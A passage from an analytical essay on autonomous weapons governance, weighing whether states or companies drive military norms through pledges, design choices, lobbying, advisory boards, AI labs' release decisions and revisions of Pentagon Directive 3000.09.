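| Low military value | States gave up lasers meant to blind permanently but kept "dazzlers", which blind for a short time | The value is high where jamming cuts radio links |
| Perceived horror | The bans on chemical weapons built on an ancient taboo against poison | Many people find a machine's choice to kill repugnant, but the wounds are ordinary ones |
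| A clear line | "No gas" left little to interpret | Governments disagree about how much human control to require |
| Ability to comply in combat | Limits on submarine warfare broke down because they were impractical at sea | An operator cannot approve a strike after jamming has cut the link |
| Ability to check on others | The United States and the Soviet Union could watch each other's missiles by satellite | A software update may decide whether a drone waits for approval |
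| Few states needed | Two countries could settle the main nuclear treaties | Dozens of countries can build armed drones |

States sometimes refrain from using weapons that have military value. Gas is useful, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, yet most states have not used it. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint to the suffering gas causes and to fear that the enemy would respond in kind. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with it. A limit on autonomous weapons would need a similar fear to sustain it, but most governments currently seem to fear lacking these weapons more than facing them.

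They also find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it works. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs without any agreement. If that is right, the long dispute in Geneva over whether a text on autonomous weapons should be binding matters less than both sides suppose. A simple voluntary rule might restrain armies more than a complicated treaty. But this supports the American preference for voluntary norms only if the norms are clear, and a government that wants freedom to act has an incentive to keep them vague.

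In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) argues that secrecy helps explain why states so rarely restrict a weapon before anyone has it. A country in the lead keeps its work secret so that rivals cannot copy it, but secrecy also prevents each side from judging who is ahead. By the time the leader learns how close its rivals are, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader cannot leave a competition it cannot win. An early limit appeals only to an unusually farsighted state with reason to think its lead will be short. Canfil supports the argument with a mathematical model of how states learn, case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and data on anticipatory agreements since 1850.

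It became too late for an early limit on simple autonomous weapons when Israel fielded the Harpy, but it may not be too late for one on large swarms that coordinate their own attacks. Canfil's argument implies that Washington should want to limit these swarms if it expects China to catch up soon. Its resistance in Geneva would then mean either that it thinks its lead will last or that it has misjudged the race, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

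None of the conditions in the CNAS study concerns who makes a weapon or who profits from it. Supporters of the state-interest view can fairly say that it explains the main pattern in the history of arms control without reference to companies. But Scharre and Lamberth write of *perceived* military value, and that perception can depend on who informs officials. CNAS itself takes donations from arms companies, although Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supported this study. When secrecy hides a rival's progress, officials have to estimate it, and a company selling a countermeasure has a reason to give a high estimate. States may well accept or reject limits based on their security, while companies influence what states believe their security requires.

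### Who ought to decide

People who hold this view often add the moral argument that suppliers should not limit how armed forces use their products, even if they could, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Alex Karp of Palantir made this case in the Washington Post in 2019, writing that such decisions belong to elected officials, not Silicon Valley. In early 2026, Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, sided with the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military.

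Helsing, a German defense AI company founded in 2021, puts more weight on which governments get the weapons. Its representative Benjamin Tallis told the 2025 forum that an AI arms race is bad but losing one to authoritarian states would be far worse. He described autonomy as a continuation of ordinary command, in which officers have always delegated limited tasks to subordinates or weapons. He argued that democracies have more to gain from autonomy because they are better at delegating. He also said that a weapon's effects must be foreseeable, reliable and controllable, and called Helsing's investment in ethics a competitive advantage.

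These companies profit when people accept the argument. A supplier that leaves every decision about use to the government never has to turn down an order on ethical grounds, and the argument makes competitors that do look bad. Palantir took on work for Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone footage, after Google withdrew. The companies' financial interest is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

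Leaving aside the interests of those who make it, the argument is strongest when a government depends on a single supplier that can interfere during an operation. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Whatever his reasons, he had in effect a veto over an ally's military operation, though no voters had given him one. A country has good reason not to want its forces to depend on someone with that power.

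The argument is much weaker against a supplier that states its limits before signing a contract. The government can still refuse the terms, buy from someone else or build its own system. Refusing to help is different from forbidding, and democracies ordinarily let citizens and companies decline work they think wrong. The refusal begins to resemble a veto only if no substitute exists, so the argument's strength depends on how much competition there is.

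The appeal to elected government also assumes that elected people have made the decision, but officials can revise Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress. The argument also gives companies less freedom than they may want. Anduril has set up a joint venture in the United Arab Emirates, whose rulers were not elected. The company can reasonably reply that the US government must license such exports, but that makes American voters responsible for how an unelected government will use the weapons. Helsing says its purpose is to protect democracies, but somebody has to decide which countries qualify. If Helsing does so, a supplier is already deciding who may use its weapons.

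### Companies that help write the requirements

The strongest objection to the state-led view is that governments do not write their requirements alone. Before the Pentagon settles on a requirement, it commonly asks companies what they could build. A company whose drones need no operator will naturally point out that an operator slows the weapon down. If the requirement then calls for a response faster than a person can manage, it rules out human control of that response without mentioning it. The Pentagon still signs the requirement, but the company may have supplied the response time.

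Anja Kaspersen, who spoke for the engineers' association IEEE at the same forum as Tallis, said that military institutions mostly buy AI systems that someone else has already trained. These systems arrive "wrapped in marketing language" such as "trustworthy autonomy", she said, but can fail without any visible sign when conditions differ from their training data. The IEEE has written a procurement standard, P3119, to help buyers question such claims before they commit. Kaspersen said governance begins "at the level of specification", which is when companies have the most to tell an uncertain official.

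Defenders of the view reply that officials can consult suppliers without obeying them. Officials who consulted no one would write requirements that no supplier could meet. Officials can also ask rival companies to criticize one another's promises, and the ministry decides which war to prepare for before it asks how to fight it. The reply works well for large choices, such as the American commitment to deter an attack on Taiwan, which drone makers did not invent. It works less well for details, and the time an operator has to reject a target is often one of them. Rivalry doesn't help much with that detail, because every drone maker gains from needing fewer operators.

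### What would count against this view

Explanations based on state interest can easily become circular, because someone can infer whether a government needed a weapon from whether it accepted limits on it. Testing the view requires judging the threat from other evidence, such as the size of a neighbor's forces or whether a war is going on.

If this view is right, purchases of autonomous weapons should rise and fall with the threat. If the war in Ukraine ended in a durable peace and the danger around Taiwan clearly receded, governments would buy fewer of them and feel less pressure to loosen their rules, no matter how much investors had put into drone companies. Orders that kept growing for years after the danger had faded would be evidence against the view.

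If governments lead and companies follow, a country's position on binding limits should also depend more on the threats it faces than on its arms industry. A state whose neighbor becomes more dangerous should turn against limits even if it makes no autonomous weapons, and whether the state or private investors own the arms industry should matter little. The prediction fails if the positions of countries facing similar threats vary with the size of their arms industries, or if those with private industries are consistently more permissive than those with state-owned ones.

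If governments lead and companies follow, the great powers' first limits on autonomy should be ones that would barely weaken them in battle and that they could verify, even if some company lost a market. A proposed ban on a use that generals did not value would be a good test, provided that other states could detect violations. If a government refused such a ban because a manufacturer objected, even though its armed forces were willing to give up the use, it would be very hard to argue that companies only follow.

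## The views that norms grow out of use and that suppliers can set limits

A company can change what armed forces regard as acceptable without lobbying anyone or meaning to. An engineer who gives a sailor six seconds to stop an automatic gun is probably thinking only about the incoming missile. But once navies have worked that way for forty years, six seconds seems normal. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) builds a theory on this idea. Other writers also think that product design matters, but they are more hopeful, because a company that can design a weapon to act alone can also refuse to, and may persuade others to refuse.

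### How practice makes norms

Scholars of international norms have mostly studied public argument, in which campaigners persuade some governments, those governments persuade others, and a treaty records the result. Bode and Huelss object that militaries develop, test and use a weapon for years before that argument begins. By then, military routines already contain judgments about what is acceptable.

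The theory depends on a distinction between fundamental and procedural norms. A fundamental norm concerns what is right, such as sparing civilians, and governments debate it openly. A procedural norm concerns what works inside an organization, such as reacting quickly or following the chain of command, and outsiders rarely debate it because it looks technical. Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can also give fundamental norms their content, whereas most scholars assume that procedures merely carry them out. For example, "human control" is vague enough that it can come to mean watching a screen and pressing a button only to stop an attack, if that is the standard procedure.

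Efficiency can also become a moral argument. Armed forces value drones partly because they put no pilot at risk, and the public thinks it right to protect soldiers. *In Corporate We Trust* (Vincent, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 61 percent of American respondents said they would support autonomous weapons if these were the most effective way to protect US troops. The question was hypothetical, so the survey is evidence that the argument persuades people, but it does not show that years of using such weapons changed their minds.

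### Air defense as the main example

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defense systems, which at least sixty states have operated. These systems originated in the 1970s, when navies feared that crews could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Manufacturers automated target detection and tracking and, in some modes, firing. One result was the American Phalanx, a shipboard gun that entered service in 1980 and has sold about 850 units. Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode to detect and engage a target.

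The operator's job changed from finding and judging targets to supervising a machine that does both. Operators may have little to do for hours, then have seconds to judge a situation they have not been following closely, using information the machine has selected. Each upgrade automated a few more tasks, so the operator's role could shrink without anyone deciding how small it should be.

The American Patriot missile system is the best evidence for this account. In automatic mode, once the crew has set it to "ready", it can fire without further human action unless the crew vetoes it. The Army was so confident in this mode after the 1991 Gulf War that it reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. In 2003, Patriots in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. These were two of the system's eleven engagements in the invasion. The software had classified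 the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training had about a minute to decide. The Army already knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but had not properly warned the crews.

Iran Air Flight 655 fits the theory less well. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the new Aegis combat system, shot down the airliner four minutes after it appeared on radar, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew thought the aircraft was descending, but Aegis correctly showed it climbing. Bode and Watts blame the complexity of the system, which had changed the airliner's track number without the captain's knowledge and given the old number to a Navy plane that was landing. That criticism of the design is fair, but the crew would have had a better chance of avoiding the mistake if they had relied more on the machine's altitude reading, so this is not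 a case of people deferring to automation. Bode and Watts also discuss the airliners that missile crews shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but it is unclear how far either crew relied on automation.

The Navy responded to the 1988 disaster with seven years of research and better displays. In Bode and Watts's view, the norm survives such failures because each accident leads to a better screen or more training, and nobody asks whether the operator's reduced role is acceptable. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode* summarizes her argument that diplomats in UN debates have endorsed the emerging norm without examining it, mostly by ignoring it and occasionally by approving of it. Bode and Watts even cite a paper by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as suggesting that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome raise no problem of human control.

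That may show how normal such systems have become. But campaigners may also accept the Phalanx because it usually fires at missiles over open water, which even a strict principle might allow. Supporting the theory would require evidence that tolerance has spread from shooting down missiles to attacking vehicles and people.

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), Bode finds a similar reduction of human control in loitering munitions. Many appear to have a latent ability to attack without human approval, although their makers say an operator stays in control. STM, for example, advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" for its Kargu-2 before the UN report on Libya, and stressed the operator's role afterward. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine uses loitering munitions that need no human approval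 in the final stage of an attack. The practice has therefore spread, but Russian jamming explains Ukraine's choice at least as well as a norm inherited from naval guns does.

### How design gives companies influence

Bode and Huelss write mainly about states, and Bode describes the reduced role of operators as the unintended result of states' choices over decades. But much of this practice begins with a manufacturer's design choices, which would not appear in a lobbying record. In Ruigrok (2026), *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that the choices that determine human control are often made during design, and that only some things can be changed once a system is in use. An army that buys the weapon trains its crews around the manufacturer's choices, and if twenty armies buy it, their crews learn similar habits.

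The customer limits this influence. A navy facing a missile that arrives in seconds needs a fast gun whoever makes it, and will write that speed into the requirement. Companies have more freedom over what the requirement leaves open. A company's influence would be clearest if it added an autonomous mode that no customer had requested, because a commander under pressure might one day switch it on.

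Companies also show officers what future practice could look like. In *Demonstrating the Future of War*, Vanderborght and Nadibaidze (2025) study the videos and presentations that Anduril and Palantir use to promote their products. In an April 2025 talk, Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, described a Chinese attack on Taiwan that American forces were too few to stop, and then the same war with fleets of Anduril's autonomous systems fending off the invasion. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze argue that such presentations let companies claim expertise in wars that nobody has fought, and they point out that the videos include no civilians. It is unclear how far the videos persuade officials, as with the stories that Schwarz describes.

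### When use does not lead to acceptance

The theory risks becoming circular because Bode and Huelss reject the common assumption that a norm exists independently of the behavior it guides. If we infer the norm from what crews do, we cannot then use it to explain what they do. A crew may also think six seconds is wrong but accept it for lack of an alternative. Better evidence would come from how people react when someone departs from the routine. If investigators criticized an officer for taking time to verify a target, or if commanders had to justify using manual mode, we would have grounds for saying that the routine is a norm and not just a habit.

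History includes cases on both sides. Bode and Huelss (2022) acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* that states regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them, but banned blinding lasers before these were fully operational. Vincent adds the example of the Eisenhower administration, which tried to present atomic weapons as ordinary ones and steadily added them to American forces, partly because they seemed cheap. She takes this as support for the theory, and it suggests that procedural reasons can drive procurement. But it counts against the stronger claim that practice makes a weapon acceptable, because the United States built and deployed these weapons for decades while using them remained close to unthinkable.

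The Patriot's later history also fits the theory poorly. After the 2003 accidents, the American military required Patriot crews to get specific permission from an Air Force authority before firing. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had long worked on the system, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a check. Bode and Watts mention the change only in a footnote, but it deserves more weight. The military restored human control even though doing so weakened its defenses and no treaty required it. It may have acted so firmly because the accidents killed its own and its ally's airmen.

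### Companies that promote restraint

Political scientists use the term "norm entrepreneur" for someone who tries to persuade enough states to adopt a new norm. Most of the norm entrepreneurs they have studied are campaigners, but a company can also be one. A company has the advantage of understanding the technology, and it can change its own products without waiting for a treaty.

Microsoft is the usual model for a supplier setting limits. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention, under which governments would promise not to launch cyberattacks on civilians or civilian infrastructure in peacetime. They would also report software flaws to the makers instead of keeping them secret for later use. Smith wanted an independent body to identify attackers, and he wanted technology companies to promise to stay neutral, helping customers defend themselves and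 helping no government attack. In 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies made a similar promise in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. That year France also launched the Paris Call, a non-binding declaration that many governments joined, but governments never negotiated the convention itself.

The proposal suited Microsoft, which loses money and trust when attacks exploit flaws in Windows. A company is more likely to keep promoting a norm that serves its interests, so Microsoft's self-interest is no reason to dismiss the proposal. But it does limit how far the model applies to autonomous weapons, because a drone maker loses nothing when its drone hits a target. A company that sells robots to warehouses, however, has good reason to worry that people will come to see robots as weapons.

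### What robot makers promised

Robotics and AI companies have made several public commitments on armed robots and autonomous weapons.

| Commitment | Who made it | What they promised | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearpath's refusal, 2014 | Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles | Not to build armed robots that leave people out of the decision to attack | Possible weapons contracts, though it kept its other military customers |
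| Open letter to the CCW, 2017 | More than a hundred heads of AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk | Nothing about their own products; they urged governments to act | Nothing |
| Future of Life Institute pledge, 2018 | More than 160 companies and organizations, including Google DeepMind, and about 2,400 individuals | Not to take part in or support making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons | Little at the time, since few of them sold weapons |
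| Robot makers' letter, 2022 | Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and Unitree | Not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so | Possible sales of armed robots to armies and police |

The promises differ in scope. Mounting a rifle on a remote-controlled robot dog would break the 2022 promise but not Clearpath's, because a person would still fire the rifle. In the 2022 letter, the signatories also said they did not object to the technologies that governments already use to defend themselves.

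These commitments have no end date and no one to enforce them, so whether they still stand in 2026 depends on what each company does. The 2018 pledge has weakened most visibly. Google, which owns DeepMind, dropped its own ban on weapons work in 2025, and Musk's company xAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon the same year. Neither step necessarily breaks the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, but both bring the signatories closer to work that would. Rockwell Automation, a maker of factory equipment, has owned Clearpath since 2023 and now decides whether to keep the founder's promise.

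A supplier's limits can also fail when the supplier keeps its promise, because anyone can buy a general-purpose robot through a dealer and bolt a gun to it. In 2024 the Chinese army exercised in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one made by Unitree, a Chinese company. Unitree said that it does not sell to the military. If that is true, an army may still have armed one of its robots.

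### Whether cheap promises matter

One objection is that these companies gave up sales they were never going to make, which is largely true of the people who signed in 2017 and 2018. The 2022 signatories may even have gained, because the letter reassured their civilian customers. Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells robot dogs to the military, did not sign. Clearpath is a partial exception because it already had military customers who might have wanted armed robots, but the size of the future business it gave up is unknown.

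Supporters can reply that a norm does not require sacrifice from its advocates. The chemical industry, for example, supported a treaty against chemical weapons even though it earned little from such weapons and so had little to lose. A hundred signatures from people who give up little may do more to persuade governments than one refusal that involves a large sacrifice, because the signatures suggest that people who understand the technology are worried about it.

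Promises that are easy to make, however, do very little to keep the technology from an army, because the army can buy from a company that did not sign. Even a refusal that loses a company business can fail for the same reason. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to another provider.

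### Release decisions as arms control

Frontier labs sometimes have a product that no one else can supply, at least for a few months. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the labs can change global security faster than governments can write rules, and that their decisions about whether and how to release models directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. They call for "anticipatory arms control", meaning restraint before a technology becomes militarized or hard to restrict. Older treaties limited objects that states could define and monitor, an approach that does not fit AI models well because a model's danger depends on who uses it and what information it can reach. They therefore want labs to work out limits with governments and weapons experts.

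In April 2026 they brought more than a hundred such people together near Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The organizers then published seven principles, including that AI developers must help anticipate risks. The project concerns nuclear and biological weapons, but part of its reasoning also applies to autonomous ones, because an army cannot build a weapon around a model it cannot get.

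Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in the same month is the main example of a supplier setting limits. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so the company kept it from the public. According to UN Today, Anthropic gave access to about forty technology firms and selected institutions, and gave up revenue to control who got it first, although no government had told it to. The decision worked much like an export control, except that a company imposed it. It is also a better answer than the robotics pledges to the objection that such limits require little sacrifice, although Anthropic presumably gained something from looking careful. Anthropic's restrictions on military use of its models are separate from this decision.

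However, a lab's decision binds only that lab, whereas arms control normally binds rivals too. Just Security points out that the next company with such a model may release it widely, or publish its weights, after which no one can withdraw it. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, complains that AI companies are writing their own weapons policies, which are not accountable to any of the existing regimes. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies.

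The US government soon limited the labs' freedom to decide. An executive order in June 2026 provided for the government to preview certain models before any other outside partner, an arrangement that RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls "voluntary", in quotation marks. Ten days later, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two of its models. The company had no quick way to check its users' citizenship, so it switched both off for everyone. The government may have been turning Anthropic's own example of restricted access into a rule, which is what a norm entrepreneur hopes for, or it may have seen the same danger independently. In either case, the company had less say than before.

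### What each view predicts

Bode, Huelss and colleagues, in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, expect that without global regulation, states' use of autonomous weapons will keep shaping the norms of war. If they are right, written rules should mostly confirm what armed forces already do. A future treaty or directive would exempt the systems that many countries operate, perhaps including drones that finish an attack without human approval. The prediction fails if governments agree on a rule that forces them to withdraw or redesign a widely used weapon, particularly if no scandal or accident has turned them against it.

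The same theory implies that armies buying the same weapon will come to operate it in much the same way, even if one government wants a treaty and another opposes it. If their crews kept using it differently for years, with one army requiring manual approval and the other leaving the weapon in automatic mode, national policy would matter more than design and routine. The case that companies can influence norms without lobbying would also be much weaker.

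If companies can be effective norm entrepreneurs, then within several years of their adopting limits, competitors that sell weapons would accept similar ones, or defense ministries would write them into contracts and directives. It would count against this view if only companies with no military business to lose still kept such promises.

A supplier's limits should also last longest where the military has no good substitute for the product, and they should weaken as rivals catch up. If a supplier with a clear technical lead gave up its limits as quickly as one with many competitors, or if the government compelled it to drop them, a scarce product would not be enough to let a company set limits.

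## Whether lobbying, advisers and hiring change military doctrine

Arms companies have excellent access to the people who make military policy. They donate to legislators, hire retired generals, fund think tank research and sit on official advisory boards. It is much less clear that policy would be different without this access. The effect of access may also depend on the policy, since a company has every reason to lobby for larger orders but may care little about the rules its customer follows when firing.

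### Donations, lobbying and votes

In the 2020 election cycle, American arms companies and people linked to them gave $51.5 million to candidates and political funds, with somewhat more going to Republicans than to Democrats. Perlo-Freeman compares this with $2 billion from finance, insurance and real estate, and $683 million from the health industry. But few other donors take much interest in defense, so arms companies have little competition for legislators' attention on the subject.

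Legislators who receive more of this money tend to vote for larger military budgets. In 2022 the advocacy group Public Citizen found that members of the two congressional armed services committees who voted to increase the budget had received, on average, more than three times as much from the industry as those who voted against. This comparison cannot show that the money changed any votes, because companies prefer to support legislators who already agree with them.

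In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and congressional votes across many industries. In about three quarters of cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. Legislators' own beliefs, their party and their voters explained nearly all of how they voted. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that companies buy votes, but recorded votes may miss other kinds of influence. For example, a company could persuade a committee's staff to add a sentence to a thousand-page bill without having to win a vote on it.

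Donations seem to buy access. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, who were campaign donors. The organization told randomly chosen offices that these people were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they knew about the donations. Because the offices were chosen at random, the donations must explain the difference. But the experiment ended with the meetings, so it doesn't show that donors got what they asked for.

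Lobbying totals are even weaker evidence about doctrine. Lockheed Martin regularly reports spending more than $10 million a year on federal lobbying. Frontier labs spend less, but their totals are growing quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's rose from $1.76 million to about $3 million, and Anthropic's from $720,000 to about $3 million. US law requires a company to disclose its total and list the subjects it lobbied on, but not what it spent on each, so a lab's $3 million could have gone mostly to lobbying on copyright or chip exports. The law also does not count what people say while serving on official advisory committees as lobbying, and some of the technology industry's most senior people have advised the government on autonomous weapons through such committees.

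### Former officials at arms companies

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, has twice counted former Pentagon officials at contractors. In 2006, 52 contractors employed 2,435 former generals, admirals, senior executives and acquisition officials. At least 422 could have been working on contracts that their former office or command was responsible for, and nine on the same contracts they had once overseen. In 2019, 14 large contractors employed about 1,700 such people. Perlo-Freeman also cites a Quincy Institute study which found that 26 of the 32 four-star officers who retired between June 2018 and July 2023 went to work for the arms industry. That count includes consultants and people at financial firms that invest in the industry.

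These counts show that the revolving door is heavily used, but they don't measure what companies gain from it. In 2014 Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser studied how stock prices responded to the Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointments of six administrations. A company's shares rose unusually when the government announced the appointment of someone from that company. Close competitors' shares did not, so general good news about defense is unlikely to explain the rise. Shares also rose when a company hired a former official. Investors evidently expect these connections to be worth money. But they were probably thinking about contracts, and a company can win valuable contracts without any change in what the military considers acceptable.

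Linking the revolving door to doctrine would require a different study, such as one testing whether officials who later joined drone makers had argued for looser rules more often than colleagues who did not join them. The Pentagon does not publish the internal drafts and comments that such a study would need.

### Contractors' money at think tanks

In 2025 the Quincy Institute reported that the Pentagon's top hundred contractors had given at least $34.7 million to 50 leading American think tanks over five years. The largest recipients included CNAS and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), both of which write about autonomous weapons. Quincy argues for a smaller military budget, so it has a reason to publicize this funding.

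In *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied how funders shape research on nuclear weapons policy. They interviewed grant managers and current and former think-tank employees, and described three kinds of influence. Occasionally a funder or manager censors a text. More often, analysts avoid subjects that might upset a donor. The third kind, which they call perspective filtering, requires no pressure on anyone. Funders support people whose views they already like, and critics of those views find it harder to make a career.

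The interviews reveal pressures that a list of donations would not show. However, people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk, and the study could not measure how different the published research would have been with other funders. It also does not trace whether the research affected government policy. The study is good evidence that money narrows debate about nuclear weapons, and somewhat weaker evidence that it narrows debate about autonomous weapons, where philanthropic funders and universities are also active.

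Two CSIS articles on the Pentagon's autonomy directive show how hard it is to detect such bias in a particular text. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the belief that the directive bans autonomous weapons. The correction was accurate, but it also suited companies hoping to sell such weapons. In 2026, *Defining Autonomy* urged the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software between finding a target and striking it as a weapon system, and to work more closely with industry. Software companies would like the closer cooperation, but the proposed definition of a weapon system could bring more of their products under the Pentagon's rules.

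### The commission that advised against a ban

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise Congress and the president. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired the commission. Its 15 members included one person each from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The vice-chair, Robert Work, was a former deputy secretary of defense who had joined the board of Raytheon, a missile maker that is now part of RTX. Other members came from universities, research institutes and venture capital.

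Schmidt's interests were unusually broad. From 2016 to 2020 he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives and academics that advises the Pentagon. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested in several AI startups while leading the commission. He later entered the weapons business, and in July 2025 his company Swift Beat agreed to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones.

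In its final report, in March 2021, the commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that governments had not agreed on a definition, that nobody could verify compliance, and that Russia and China would probably break their promises. It also said that well-tested autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorized their use. The commission's advice had mixed results.

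| What the commission advised | What followed |
|---|---|
| Oppose a treaty ban on autonomous weapons | The United States kept the position it already held |
| Affirm publicly that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to do the same | The Biden administration put this in its 2022 nuclear policy, and Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control in November 2024 |
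| Have the Pentagon's AI center report to the secretary of defense | Congress put it under the deputy secretary in the defense act for 2021 |
| Raise federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Congress came nowhere near this amount |

The advice on a treaty is poor evidence of influence because the government had taken its position earlier. In November 2017, before the commission existed, American diplomats in Geneva were calling negotiations on a binding text premature. The report may have made it harder for the six-week-old Biden administration to change course, but there is little sign that the administration wanted to.

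The members' commercial interests also explain the advice on a treaty less well than critics might expect. Amazon and Oracle mostly sell computing, which the Pentagon would have needed with or without a ban on autonomous weapons. They stood to gain much more from government spending on AI, but Congress ignored the commission's most expensive proposal for it. In 2022 all four companies won places on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, but the Pentagon had started trying to buy such a service before the commission first met.

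Schmidt's other panel, the Defense Innovation Board, is a better example of advisers' ideas reaching a weapons directive. In 2019 it proposed five ethical principles for military AI, including that the Pentagon should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon adopted a revised version in 2020 and wrote the principles into its autonomy directive in 2023. A board with many technology executives therefore helped change doctrine, but the change was a mild safeguard, since few companies would object in principle to the Pentagon being able to turn a system off.

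The Pentagon's newest advisers have a much more direct stake in autonomous weapons. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which is to identify the technologies that the US military will need to master. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's co-directors are Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds AI models; Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells autonomous weapons; and Newt Gingrich, the former speaker of the House. Letting Luckey help define what the military needs gives Anduril an obvious opportunity. If the project recommended something that officers had previously resisted and the Pentagon then adopted it, that would be evidence of influence.

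The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in the same speech, raises a similar concern. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its approved mission includes "integrating the Joint Force and industry" to build unmanned weapons quickly. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, is leading the effort to set it up by October 2027. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command that would be responsible for developing doctrine. If Congress agrees, the people who write doctrine for drones will belong to an organization that exists to field more of them. That could loosen doctrine even without lobbying by companies.

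### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's autonomy directive includes a vague requirement for human judgment. It also requires senior officials' approval before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and again before the military fields it. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, and it exempts some classes from this review, mainly supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

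Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012, five years before Anduril existed. Its stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that nobody meant to hit.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, partly because its own rules require an update every ten years. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to guide programs through the review. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense, a trade news site, that the revision imposed no major new limits and would help weapons developers by clarifying a vague process. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version kept many of the old one's shortcomings.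 The group asked for transparent reviews, sparing use of waivers and a treaty.

The 2023 version did loosen the rules in one way, by exempting supervised autonomous weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels from attack by other machines. Companies that build unmanned vessels benefit from this exemption and may have asked for it. But a navy that plans to use these vessels needs some way to protect them, so we would expect the change even without lobbying.

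The rest of the 2023 text is evidence against the view that industry loosens the rules. Schwarz reports that venture investment in American military startups more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, yet the revision kept the human-judgment requirement and both reviews. Drone makers may not have objected to these limits. In 2024 Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TechCrunch that nobody, including Congress, wanted weapons that decide to kill entirely on their own. He may have been protecting his company's reputation, but his statement doesn't suggest he opposed the directive.

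Companies could still influence how officials apply the rules. A reviewer might accept a manufacturer's test results too readily, or agree that a drone is only semi-autonomous and so needs no review. Outsiders cannot check because the Pentagon refuses to discuss its reviews of particular weapons, as DefenseScoop (2023) found when it asked. Secrecy about a weapon's capabilities is reasonable, but refusing to say how many weapons have passed or failed review is harder to justify.

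In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, Trump then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and called for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". The memorandum helps companies that want quick sales, but it also requires agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on, so the administration was not simply doing what AI companies wanted.

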